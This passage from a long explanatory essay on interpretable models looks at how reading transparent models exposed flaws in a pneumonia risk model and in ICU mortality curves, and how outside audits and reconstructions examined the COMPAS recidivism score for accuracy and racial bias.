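Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to estimate what an action would change, explain the problem differently. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) uses the pneumonia model as one of its examples. The model's developers estimated risk under current care, then treated it as the risk at home. On this view, the developers asked the wrong question of the data. The fault would be the same in a black box or a three-term formula, and more data or computing would not remove it.

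Recording the treatment doesn't necessarily help either. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a New Zealand formula for the risk of heart disease and stroke, derived from more than 400,000 patients, that includes the use of blood pressure medicine. For one example patient, the formula gives a five-year risk of 11% with the medicine and 8% without it. The risk is probably higher with the medicine because people taking it had a history of high blood pressure that the formula doesn't include, so the difference isn't a reason for her to stop.

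The problem is worse in the invented region, where every asthma patient went to intensive care and nobody else did. A column for intensive care would be identical to the column for asthma, so no method could separate their effects.

Training only on patients who received the treatment has a similar problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted how patients would fare on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had been on the machine, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whom to put on it. The pneumonia project likewise used only hospital patients to decide who should be in hospital.

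The proposed remedy is prediction under intervention, which means estimating a patient's risk if a doctor were to take a specified action. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) writes it as

R^a(τ | X) = Pr(T^a < τ | X)

*X* stands for the facts known about the patient, *a* is the treatment plan, and *T^a* is the time the event would happen under that plan. An ordinary prediction model leaves out the *a*. For the pneumonia project, *a* would be "treat at home" and the event would be death. *Risk-based decision making* (2023) adds that developers should state the possible actions, the outcome, the time span and the inputs.

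The choice of which risk to estimate can change the answer a great deal. In a 2020 paper, van Geloven and colleagues used data on 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis to estimate the ten-year risk of death for a 50-year-old on the most common type. The risk was 43% given the kidney transplants available at the time, and 59 to 62% if nobody received a transplant. The risk of dying before getting a transplant was 34%.

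Estimating the risk without treatment requires strong assumptions. The data must include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome, and some patients of every kind must have gone without the treatment. The pneumonia records don't meet the second requirement because nobody in them stayed at home, so no causal method could have estimated the at-home risk of asthma patients from them. An editor choosing a height for the asthma curve lacks the same information. Trying to make the estimate would still have shown the project that it needed other data.

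*A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) describes two main ways to predict outcomes under hypothetical interventions. Researchers can add treatment effects measured in clinical trials to an ordinary prediction model, or they can estimate risks and treatment effects together from records of routine care. In 1995, Ambrosino and colleagues already planned to check their model on a study that included patients treated at home. Such data would have helped, but doctors tend to send home the patients who look well, which introduces another source of confounding.

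### Accurate and harmful

The causal critics also argue that monitoring a model's accuracy after hospitals start using it does not reliably reveal harm. In the radiotherapy example of van Amsterdam and colleagues, for instance, withholding treatment raised the AUC. They prove, for a simple case with one yes-or-no input and one treatment, that the same change in AUC can indicate harm in one setting and benefit in another.

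The pneumonia model is the opposite case in their result. Hospitals had been treating everyone as an inpatient, the outcome was a bad one, and the model would reserve hospital care for high-risk patients. Under those conditions, a harmful model loses AUC. In the invented region, AUC would fall from 0.53 to 0.45, worse than guessing, because the group ranked safest would now be dying at home, at twice the rate of the others or more. So monitoring could in principle have caught the asthma problem, but only after patients had died. In a model with 46 inputs, deaths in one small group might also have barely changed the overall AUC.

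Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, has a similar limitation. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for the same simple case, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to act on it, either the doctors changed no treatments or the changes made no difference to patients. A model that helps patients should become less accurate, because some of the deaths it predicted don't happen.

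*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) recommends a trial that randomly assigns some groups of clinicians to get the model, then compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other groups. Such a trial directly tests the model's effect on patients. For the pneumonia model, though, it would have meant sending some asthma patients home, whereas the project found the problem by reading a rule.

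The best reply to the causal diagnosis is that inspecting the model revealed patients for whom its assumption was likely to fail. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote in their 1995 paper that the model assumed low-risk inpatients would do no worse at home, but they did not identify a group for whom this was likely to be false. The asthma rule identified one, and the 2015 curves added two more candidates, patients with chest pain and patients with chronic lung disease. Even van Geloven and colleagues, who argue that the issue is causal, cite the asthma finding as their evidence that the assumption was false.

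Reading a transparent model can also mislead. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a British study of more than 17 million adults in which a readable model gave current smokers a lower risk of dying from COVID-19 than non-smokers. The researchers warned against taking this as cause and effect, but policymakers at first did, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to protect vulnerable people. A likely explanation is that the model also included lung diseases, which smoking causes, so the harm from smoking appeared under those terms instead.

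A reader is also likely to question only the patterns that look wrong. The asthma pattern stood out because doctors knew asthma was dangerous. In the radiotherapy example, the model's only curve would show that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner. A cancer specialist would agree with that curve and see no reason to edit it.

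## What else have people found by reading medical models?

Doctors had to tell the pneumonia researchers that the asthma rule was suspicious, because the rule looked like any other. Other faults are easier to spot because the curve has an odd shape. A risk that stays flat between 40 and 120 heartbeats a minute, or drops at one exact laboratory value, looks strange even to someone with no medical training. Working out the cause takes longer, because the same shape can come from how staff filled in a database, how doctors treat patients, too few patients at that value, or a real change in risk.

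### Heart rates of zero

In the 2015 pneumonia model, predicted risk is high for patients with heart rates of 10 to 30 beats a minute and for those above 125, but it barely changes between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues checked the records to find out why and found that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, while 91% had a heart rate of 0. The database used 0 for both normal and unrecorded findings.

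In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) measured the effect with an EBM. The training data had no patients with recorded heart rates between 38 and 125, so the training procedure filled that gap with the risk of the sicker patients on either side. The resulting curve adds 0.22 to the log-odds inside the gap and −0.04 at zero. For an otherwise average patient with a normal heart rate, the predicted risk is therefore 9.6% if a nurse enters the rate as 0 and 12.1% if the nurse enters it as 72. Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees and neural networks to behave similarly.

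The fault does no harm as long as everyone who uses the model also enters zero for a normal heart rate. The held-back test records follow that convention too, so the problem doesn't show up in the AUC. But if a hospital connected the model to a monitor that supplied the actual rate, the model would overestimate the risk for nearly every patient with a normal heartbeat. The hospital would then admit people who could have gone home. This is a safer mistake than the asthma one, though it would defeat the model's purpose.

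This finding is well confirmed, because anyone with the records can count the patients in the gap. Cooper and colleagues described the coding in 1997, but Chen and colleagues report that previous users of the data had not noticed the problem. Their repair lowers the curve between 38 and 125 to roughly its level at zero. It treats heart rates of 45 and 120 as equally safe, because the data don't distinguish between them.

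### Blood tests that nobody ordered

Most patients in the pneumonia records also have a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The model gives these patients a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked healthy. If so, the zero reflects a doctor's judgement, and it makes sense for the model to use it until doctors change how they order the test, for example by testing everybody.

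Chen and colleagues tried this kind of explanation on MIMIC-II, a set of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. They trained EBMs to predict which measurements would be missing instead of which patients would die. Urea was more likely to be missing when a patient's temperature was between 36 and 37.5 °C, which fits the idea that doctors skip the test for patients who seem well.

Chen and colleagues' model for predicting whether a sodium value was missing reached an AUC of about 0.99. Its strongest input was bilirubin, a substance that the liver clears from the blood. The log-odds of missing sodium rose by 0.93 on average when bilirubin was missing and fell by 0.4 when it was present, whatever its level. Chen and colleagues explain that laboratories measure bilirubin as part of a large panel of tests that always includes sodium, while a smaller panel includes sodium but not bilirubin.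 This is one of the better-supported interpretations of a curve because it matches how laboratories work.

### A dip at the average

Many developers fill in a missing value with the average of the known ones. In the Boston records, 60% of patients had no P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs move oxygen from the air into the blood. The average for the other 40% was 323.6, so every patient with no ratio got that value. The EBM's curve shows risk falling as the ratio rises, as it should, but with a deep, narrow dip at about 323.

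Chen and colleagues trace the dip to a bedside test in which a clinician pinches a patient's fingertip and watches how fast the colour returns. If it returns quickly, staff don't measure the ratio, so most of the 60% had healthy lungs. The average is enough to show where the dip comes from, although Chen and colleagues don't report asking the unit's staff about the fingertip test.

The dip could hurt the patients whose ratio really is about 323. Their lungs are impaired, but the model gives them the low risk of the much larger healthy group. Removing the dip by hand would not help, because both groups sit at the same point on the curve and any single height is wrong for one of them. The developer has to give missing values in the data their own code, such as −1. In his 2022 slides, Caruana recommends using such codes from the start.

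Chen and colleagues take ratios near 1,000 on the same curve as a sign of good lungs, but healthy lungs breathing ordinary air give a ratio below 500. Some of the highest values may be recording errors too.

Replacing missing values with the average leaves the average unchanged, so a program can check for a dip or spike at that exact point on each curve. Chen and colleagues built a detector that measures how sharply a curve bends at each step, picks out the most extreme 5% or so, and warns the developer if the step containing the average is among them. It warned about 4 of the 13 continuous inputs in the Boston records, including heart rate, where the spike was too small for the researchers to have noticed by eye.

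More sophisticated ways of filling in missing values can do more damage. Chen and colleagues tried predicting each missing value from the patient's other measurements, and averaging the values of similar patients. Both methods gave the missing patients P/F ratios that were too low, probably because they could learn only from patients whom doctors had thought worth measuring. The filled-in values lowered the predicted risk of genuinely ill patients across a wide range of ratios, from 0 to 800. This is hard to notice because a curve that is too low over a wide range has no spike. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing separate curves for patients with measured and filled-in values, which makes the difference visible.

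A code for missing data can also be the same as a real value. *Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) describes this problem with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 for a completely unresponsive patient to 15 for a responsive one. Staff can't score a heavily sedated patient and should record that, but some enter 3 and others enter 15. A score of 3 can then mean a deep coma or a healthier patient under sedation, and the curve would have no gap or dip to show that the two are mixed.

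Chen and colleagues also propose a statistical test for whether values are missing by chance. Because each curve averages zero, its height at the missing-value code should be close to zero if the gaps are random. In simulations, the test detected 89 to 91% of the non-random gaps, while a standard test detected all of them. Unlike the standard test, the new one lets a reader see on the graph how the missing group differs. In American birth records from 2013, for example, 10% came from areas whose older certificates didn't ask for the father's education, and infants there had a slightly lower risk than average. Those areas were switching to a newer certificate, so in later years the missing group would be smaller and possibly different from the one in a model's 2013 training data.

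### Steps in the age curve

The age curve in the 2015 pneumonia model has small jumps at 67 and 86 and a drop above 100.

Caruana and colleagues thought the drop above 100 was probably overfitting, meaning that the curve follows chance patterns in the records of a few people. Very few patients were 95 or older, and the error bars are wide enough to fit a flat line. The researchers also mention that people who live past 100 may be unusually hardy. Either way, a hospital would not want to treat a 102-year-old as safer than a 90-year-old, so Wang and colleagues raised this part of the curve by hand.

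An otherwise average patient's predicted risk rises from 11.9% at age 82 to 13.6% at 86. The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact, since the error bars also widen there. Caruana and colleagues proposed retraining on other samples to see whether this jump persisted, but did not report doing so. The error bars are tighter around the jump at 67. They suggest that retirement at about 65 explains that jump by changing people's activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor early, but the jump comes about two years late for that explanation.

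Older models of the same patients could not have shown either jump. Doctors had cut age into bands for the logistic regression, such as 64–68 and 84–88, so every patient in a band got the same age score. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on the doctors' bands for all the continuous inputs, its AUC fell by about 0.01, so some of the finer detail is probably real, but we can't tell which parts from the drop in AUC. GAMs that use smooth curves, called splines, also miss the jumps.

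Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that different training procedures can produce GAMs that are equally accurate but have different or even contradictory curves. A jump that appears under only one procedure may therefore come from the procedure rather than the data.

Caruana writes in his slides that jumps at round numbers are "almost always" due to human, social or policy effects. The slides also show a possible exception, a curve on which people aged 80 look safer than people aged 77 or 82. Caruana attributes this dip to random noise that the training method added to protect people's privacy.

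### Treatment that starts at a round number

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for sudden jumps in the death rate in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. They argue that a disease gets worse gradually, so a jump at a round laboratory value suggests that doctors start a treatment there.

In an invented example, suppose the risk of death without treatment is 4% for each unit of a blood measurement, and treatment holds it at 10% whatever the measurement. Treatment then lowers the risk for anyone above 2.5 units. If every doctor starts treatment at 4 units, the observed risk climbs to 16% just below 4 and then drops to 10%, and patients between 2.5 and 4 die more often than they would with treatment. If doctors follow the threshold loosely, so that the share of patients treated rises steadily from none at 3 units to all at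 5, the drop becomes a hump that peaks at about 13%. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases of this kind, with four kinds of treatment benefit and with doctors who followed the threshold strictly or loosely.

An independent review covering measurements such as peak oxygen consumption, *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, supports the assumption that thresholds are often arbitrary. It concludes that published cut-offs often just mark the middle of the group studied.

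In the pneumonia records from the 1980s, Lengerich and colleagues found that risk rises abruptly when systolic blood pressure falls below 80. Risk also climbs quickly as urea nitrogen goes from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays level up to 80. This levelling off at 40 is stronger in men, while in women the risk rises continuously from 30 to 50. They suggest that doctors kept more closely to a threshold when treating men, but this is a guess because these records don't include treatments.

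They used two tests to search for such shapes automatically. For a jump at a threshold t in the curve f, they replace the step with a straight slope between its neighbours, which gives a second curve f̃, and calculate

T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

where Y is the patients' outcomes and X the inputs. A positive T means that the recorded deaths fit the jump better than the slope. For humps, the program looks for places where a rising curve turns downward. It ignores valleys, because many measurements have a healthy middle range. Repeating the training on 100 resampled versions of the data shows how stable each result is.

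The jump test probably overstates the evidence for jumps, because the original curve was already fitted to the patients' outcomes and Lengerich and colleagues describe no separate group of patients for the comparison. They acknowledge that some apparent jumps may reflect sparse data, and they rely on the resampling to reveal these.

### Intensive care over time

Lengerich and colleagues then compared three successive sets of intensive care records from the Boston hospital, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalisations. In the oldest set, the risk rose steeply as urea nitrogen went from 20 to 35 mg/dL, but it rose much less in the newest. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 had also smoothed out, but a jump at 80 remained in all three sets. People tend to judge a number by its first digit, so doctors may see an 80-year-old as much older than a 79-year-old. None of the jumps reported in the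 Boston records is at 67 or 86, so these records don't support the pneumonia model's jumps at those ages.

In all three datasets, predicted risk rises as blood sodium goes above the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L, then falls from 150 onwards, so patients above 155 have a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. The researchers could check whether treatment explained the fall because the newest dataset lists treatments, and patients with sodium above 150 did receive more water and electrolyte replacement. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to treat might withhold fluids from the patients who need them most.

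The other hump concerns creatinine, another sign of failing kidneys. Two widely used scores of illness severity in intensive care have a threshold at 3.5 mg/dL. In the newest records, risk is highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and falls steeply above that. The use of continuous dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock, increases sharply at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that giving such care to more patients with moderately raised creatinine could save lives. *Death by Round Numbers* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, estimated 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States, but the 2025 paper does not repeat the figure.

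The treatment data make the explanation more plausible but don't settle it. Dialysis use first rises at a creatinine of 3, where risk is highest, so only the second rise fits the drop in risk neatly. Many patients with very high creatinine may also have had kidney failure for years and be stable on regular dialysis, while a level of 4 in someone whose kidneys worked last week can mean a sudden, severe illness. In the 2015 paper's model of hospital readmissions, people with 100 to 200 outpatient visits a year similarly looked low-risk, and many of them were dialysis patients. If this difference between long-term and sudden illness is the main reason for the hump, earlier dialysis might not help the middle group. Finding out would take a trial that randomly assigns patients to earlier or later treatment, because the risk curve can't show whether earlier dialysis helps.

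### Curves that depend on their neighbours

The creatinine curve also shows only the effect of creatinine after the model has accounted for its other inputs, including urea nitrogen, which rises in kidney failure too. A patient with a creatinine of 8 will usually have high urea nitrogen, and the urea nitrogen curve adds risk back. So the patient's total predicted risk may be higher than the creatinine curve suggests, and is not necessarily lower than that of a patient with healthy kidneys.

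Caruana and colleagues warned in 2015 that their curves show correlations, and that if a developer adds or removes an input and retrains the model, the other curves change. Without urea nitrogen, for instance, the creatinine curve would probably take over part of its effect, and the hump might shrink or disappear. They could not say whether details such as the jumps in the age curve came from overfitting, other inputs, something nobody measured, or a real cause such as a change of insurer.

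In his slides, Caruana advises developers to compare the curves with those from other data, such as other years. Lengerich and colleagues did this for their intensive care findings, which makes the sodium hump more credible than the jump at 86. The comparison is limited, though, because all three datasets come from one hospital system, so a practice specific to that system would show up in all of them. The second dataset also extends the first, so the two share many patients.

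## What did transparent models show about recidivism prediction?

Researchers have used statistics for almost a hundred years to predict recidivism, or committing another crime after an earlier one. Judges in many countries now see such predictions when they decide on pretrial release, sentencing and probation, according to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020). The most disputed score in the United States is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), sold by Northpointe, now called equivant. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS has been used to assess more than a million people since 1998.

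Defendants answer some of COMPAS's 137 questions, and staff answer the rest from criminal records. The software produces several scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of any new crime and one for violent crime. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported in 2016 that Northpointe did not disclose how it calculated the scores. The public therefore could not inspect COMPAS the way the pneumonia doctors inspected their rules.

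Outsiders could still train transparent models on the same defendants. Some of these models predict new arrests directly, and anyone can check every line. Others are trained to reproduce COMPAS scores, so any conclusions about COMPAS drawn from them are inferences.

### ProPublica's audit

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. The reporters kept only the people the county had scored before trial, matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. This left 7,214 people in the analysis. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

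| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more, among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored 4 or less, among people with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the error rates in the two middle rows. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant objected that these rates don't account for how often each group reoffends. It relied on figures like those in the last row, where a high score means about the same thing for both groups. A score generally can't equalise all of these figures across groups with different arrest rates.

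Both sides analysed a faulty dataset. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could follow someone for two full years only if the county had scored them by 1 April 2014. It dropped people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) applied the same cut-off to everyone, and the overall two-year recidivism rate fell from 45.1% to 36.2%. The first and last rows of the table are therefore too high. The false positive rates hardly change, because they count only people without a new arrest, whom the mistake didn't affect. The false negative rates hardly change either.

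ProPublica also made a claim about what was inside COMPAS, based on a logistic regression of which defendants scored 5 or more. It found that black defendants were 45% more likely to score that high than white defendants with the same sex, age band, current charge level, number of prior offences and later record. ProPublica maintained in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that these other factors could not explain the gap. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a federal journal, concluded that the statistics were faulty and did not show that COMPAS was biased. An audit can measure such a gap, but finding its cause takes some knowledge of the formula.

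### A rule list as accurate as COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a model anyone could read would predict as well as COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, builds rule lists from about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Each list gets a penalty equal to the share of training records the list misclassifies plus 0.005 per rule, so an extra rule has to correct at least one more record in every 200. The program abandons a partial list as soon as it can prove that no continuation would beat the best list found so far. The final list provably has the lowest penalty on those records of any list that can be built from those conditions.

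They used 6,907 of ProPublica's records, training on nine-tenths and testing on the remainder, ten times over. The most common result was this list:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest
- otherwise, if aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest
- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest
- otherwise, predict no new arrest

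Three of the ten runs added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, a difference much smaller than the variation from one test to the next. Eight other methods, some of them black boxes, did no better.

A reader can quickly find things to object to in this list. It predicts arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record, but stops doing so when he turns 21. It predicts arrest for someone with four priors at both 25 and 70, and doesn't include how serious the offences were or how long ago they happened. Angelino and colleagues did not recommend using these particular lists. They also warned that the lists are not causal models and can't guide policy, a limit that also applied to the pneumonia model.

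Angelino and colleagues also ran the program with race as an available input, and none of the best lists used it. The lists without race still had much higher false positive rates for black defendants than for white ones, as COMPAS does. Black defendants in these records were younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants, so more of them met the lists' conditions. A model that uses only age, sex and prior offences can therefore produce the kind of gap ProPublica reported, though this doesn't prove that the gap in COMPAS has the same source.

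Readers can't see one fault in the CORELS rule list because it comes from the data. CORELS predicts a new arrest for a group when at least half of its members in the data had one, and ProPublica's dataset contained too many people with new arrests. If the extra people were spread evenly, a group with a true rearrest rate of 41% would appear to have a rate of 50%. A rule could therefore predict arrest for a group in which most people were not arrested again.

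### Two inputs

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a linear formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was nearly equivalent to COMPAS in accuracy and errors by race. People with little or no experience of criminal justice also predicted about as well as COMPAS. When Angelino and colleagues restricted CORELS to age and priors, its accuracy was also comparable to that of COMPAS. In all ten runs, it predicted an arrest for anyone with more than three priors and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

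Equivant replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that Dressel and Farid were wrong to say COMPAS used 137 inputs, because most of the questions assess what help a person needs and don't affect the risk score. It also criticised them for not checking their result on a separate sample. The first point is fair. As far as outsiders can tell from the company's guide, the violence score uses at most 26 of the questions. But correcting the count doesn't explain why the extra inputs add so little accuracy in Broward County.

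*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with untrained people and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. In three other datasets, however, the algorithms did better than the people. The Broward result is therefore weak evidence against statistical prediction in general, but better evidence that COMPAS had no advantage there over a short formula.

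### Copying the score and comparing curves

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used transparent models to study COMPAS itself. They assumed that an auditor can't send test cases to the secret model and has only a table of people's scores and what later happened to them.

The auditor first trains a GA2M, called the mimic model, to predict the secret score from the facts in the table. The auditor then trains a second GA2M on the same people and facts to predict the real outcome, here a new arrest. Both models are sums of curves, so the auditor can subtract one model's age curve from the other's, and do the same for every other input. Where the mimic's curve is higher, the score assigns more risk than the outcomes justify. Retraining both models on many different splits of the data gives a margin of error for each difference. If a score doesn't rise evenly with actual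 risk, the auditor has to rescale it before training the mimic, but the COMPAS score didn't need this.

Tan and colleagues tested the mimic model on scores whose inputs they knew. One was a published formula for finding weapons in police stops, which gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for sights or sounds of crime and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic model recovered all three numbers and gave zero to everything else. Another was a Chicago Police score. The police had released 16 facts about each person and said the score used eight of them. The mimic model's curves were flat for the other eight, including race and sex.

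For COMPAS, the mimic and the outcome model agreed on the number of priors and on ages 20 to 70. They disagreed elsewhere:

- The mimic gave black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcome model did.
- It gave women too much risk and men too little.
- It gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, although the outcome model put their risk at the highest point on the curve.

ProPublica's audit supports the result for women. Among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but Broward County wasn't using it.

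The other differences are less certain because the mimic was a poor copy, with a typical error of about 2 points on the ten-point scale. If all ten scores were equally common, always guessing the average would give a typical error of 2.9, so the mimic would account for only about half of the variation. No other kind of model did better, and adding data on 3,000 more people barely helped.

Tan and colleagues also tested for missing inputs. If the mimic and the outcome model tend to make their largest errors on the same people, both probably lack a fact that affects both the score and the outcome. The correlation between the errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores they audited. ProPublica's data contain none of the answers about work, education or drug use. In a mimic trained without those answers, part of their effect will appear as an effect of correlated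 features, such as age or race.

### Working out the age curve

*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) starts from the COMPAS developer's guide for practitioners, which gives the violence score as a weighted sum of five quantities. The weights are positive for three subscales, which cover past violence, work and education, and past noncompliance. They are negative for the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. The guide doesn't give the size of any weight. Because only the two age terms can lower the score, the lowest score among people of the same age should belong to someone who has just been arrested for the first time and has nothing else against them. A plot of everybody's unrounded score against age should therefore have a sharp lower edge, which is the age effect. If the guide is right, that edge is a straight line.

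The lowest COMPAS scores at each age fell as age rose, and they fell fastest among younger people. For the general score, each extra year lowered the score by 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that. For the violence score, each extra year lowered it by 0.205 up to about age 22 and by only 0.025 after 48. These estimates assume that, at most ages, the data include at least one person with nothing besides age raising their score. Rudin and colleagues could check this for criminal history, but not for the 22 questions on work, education and drugs.

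Rudin and colleagues answered six published replies, including one from Northpointe, in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Northpointe said that the equation in the guide was an informal description for practitioners, and that the guide was not the place to discuss transformations of the variables. The company thus came close to conceding that age enters the formula as a curve, which makes the age finding the best supported of the reconstructions. The age finding also contradicts the mimic model on teenagers, because the reconstructed curves are highest for the youngest defendants. The mimic model was probably compensating for missing answers, but nobody can be sure without the formula.

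### Race and criminal history

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict what remained, with and without race as an input. Race made little difference, and they concluded that COMPAS depends on it weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history. The published version, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), claims only that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

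The careful wording fits the numbers better. Adding race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, by 1.5 to 3%. These reductions are small, but if they reflect a constant gap between black defendants and everyone else, who each make up about half of the data, that gap would be roughly 0.2 on the unrounded general score. For someone under 33, that is about the same as a difference of three or four years in age. The missing answers on work, education and drugs could account for the whole gap.

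The 2018 version also wrongly criticizes ProPublica's regression for assuming a straight-line effect of age. The regression table shows three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. A similar objection still applies because the bands are wide. The median ages of the black and white defendants in the data are 27 and 33, which fall in the same band, although the reconstructed curve puts the scores at those ages 0.34 apart. The regression may therefore attribute to race some of what is due to age.

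Most surprisingly, Rudin and colleagues found no clear link between the general COMPAS score and the number of prior charges after subtracting the effect of age. They suggested that COMPAS might rely on questions about poverty instead. Northpointe replied that COMPAS counts arrests, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When Rudin and colleagues grouped the charges by date, the lower edge of the plot became clearer, so at least part of the 2018 finding came from counting charges instead of arrests.

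The same correction affects Rudin and colleagues' list of people with long records and low violence scores. One man had 28 prior charges, 11 of them for armed robbery, and a score of 1. They argued that this should be impossible unless his record was entered wrongly or omitted, because nothing in the formula can offset a long history. But 28 charges may come from far fewer arrests. Their own age curve also gives a 60-year-old a score about 1.5 lower than a 25-year-old's before other factors are included. Some of these scores are probably mistakes, but outsiders can't tell which.

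### Questionable inputs

Rudin and colleagues tested a model with a single rule, which predicts an arrest for anyone aged 24 or younger. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, and its false negative rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. With only one rule, it is clear that these differences arose because the black defendants tended to be younger. A transparent model makes it easier to argue about its inputs, in this case whether courts should count youth against a defendant, which is a question of values that data can't settle.

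The number of priors is harder to judge by reading the model, because it depends on the police as well as the defendant. Suppose two 30-year-old men each commit ten offences, and the police make an arrest for 20% of offences in the first man's district and 40% in the second's. The first man has two priors and the second has four, so the CORELS list predicts no arrest for the first and an arrest for the second. The second man is also more likely to be arrested again for the same behaviour, so the prediction will tend to come true. A test on held-back records would count this as a success, because it also measures reoffending by arrests.

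Sarah Desmarais, who wrote another of the replies, raised the issue of using arrests or charges instead of convictions, and Rudin and colleagues agreed that convictions were the better measure. Convictions still start with an arrest, so using them would reduce the problem but not remove it. A count of priors can never go down, and Shawn Bushway, a criminologist, was concerned that scores based on criminal history leave out what people have done since, such as joining a programme that helps former prisoners.

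The COMPAS questionnaire asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above the minimum wage, how often they have moved in the past year, and whether their mother was ever arrested. The company's guide shows which questions count toward which part of the score but omits the weights, so a defendant can't tell whether an unfavorable answer about work adds almost nothing or moves the score from 4 to 5.

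Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, argued in her reply, *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box. The policing example supports her, because the rule about priors looks sensible. Rudin and colleagues answered that ProPublica would probably not have suspected a hidden racial factor in COMPAS if everyone had known it was a simple function of age and criminal history. That is also plausible, but it concerns suspicion of the formula, not the bias in the arrests.

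### Errors a defendant can contest

Long questionnaires give clerks more chances to make mistakes. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 75% of people will have at least one error in a 137-answer questionnaire. The figure is 23% for the 26 answers that may be used in the violence score, and 3% for the three facts in the CORELS list. Auditors make mistakes too. ProPublica checked 400 of its own matches between scores and criminal records and found that 3.75% were wrong. It also illustrated bias with pairs of defendants, including a white man who scored 1 despite three drunk-driving offences and a battery. Rudin and colleagues found only two drunk-driving cases for him in the court database, both from the same day.

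Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form only after a parole board had turned him down. Finding it did not help him, because he couldn't show that it had changed his score without knowing how the formula used it.

A public formula doesn't prevent errors. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system for pretrial release, uses nine factors, and its calculation is fully public. In San Francisco, someone entered a defendant's criminal history as much shorter than it was, and the court released him. He was then accused of killing a bystander. Anyone with the correct figure could recompute the score by hand, but the error is found only if someone checks.

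In *Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score in sentencing because the score was only advice, but it required a written warning that the company keeps the weighting of factors secret. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, pointed out in his reply to Rudin and colleagues that this leaves the judge understanding the score no better than the defence does. For example, a judge who learns that a defendant has finished drug treatment cannot tell how far that should lower a COMPAS score of 7, or whether the score already reflects it.

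Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables, logic and scoring, but defendants don't have that access. In 2020, Rudin and colleagues reported that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent, which would let someone in Rodríguez's position correct one answer and work out the new score.

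## What did audits of published medical scores find?

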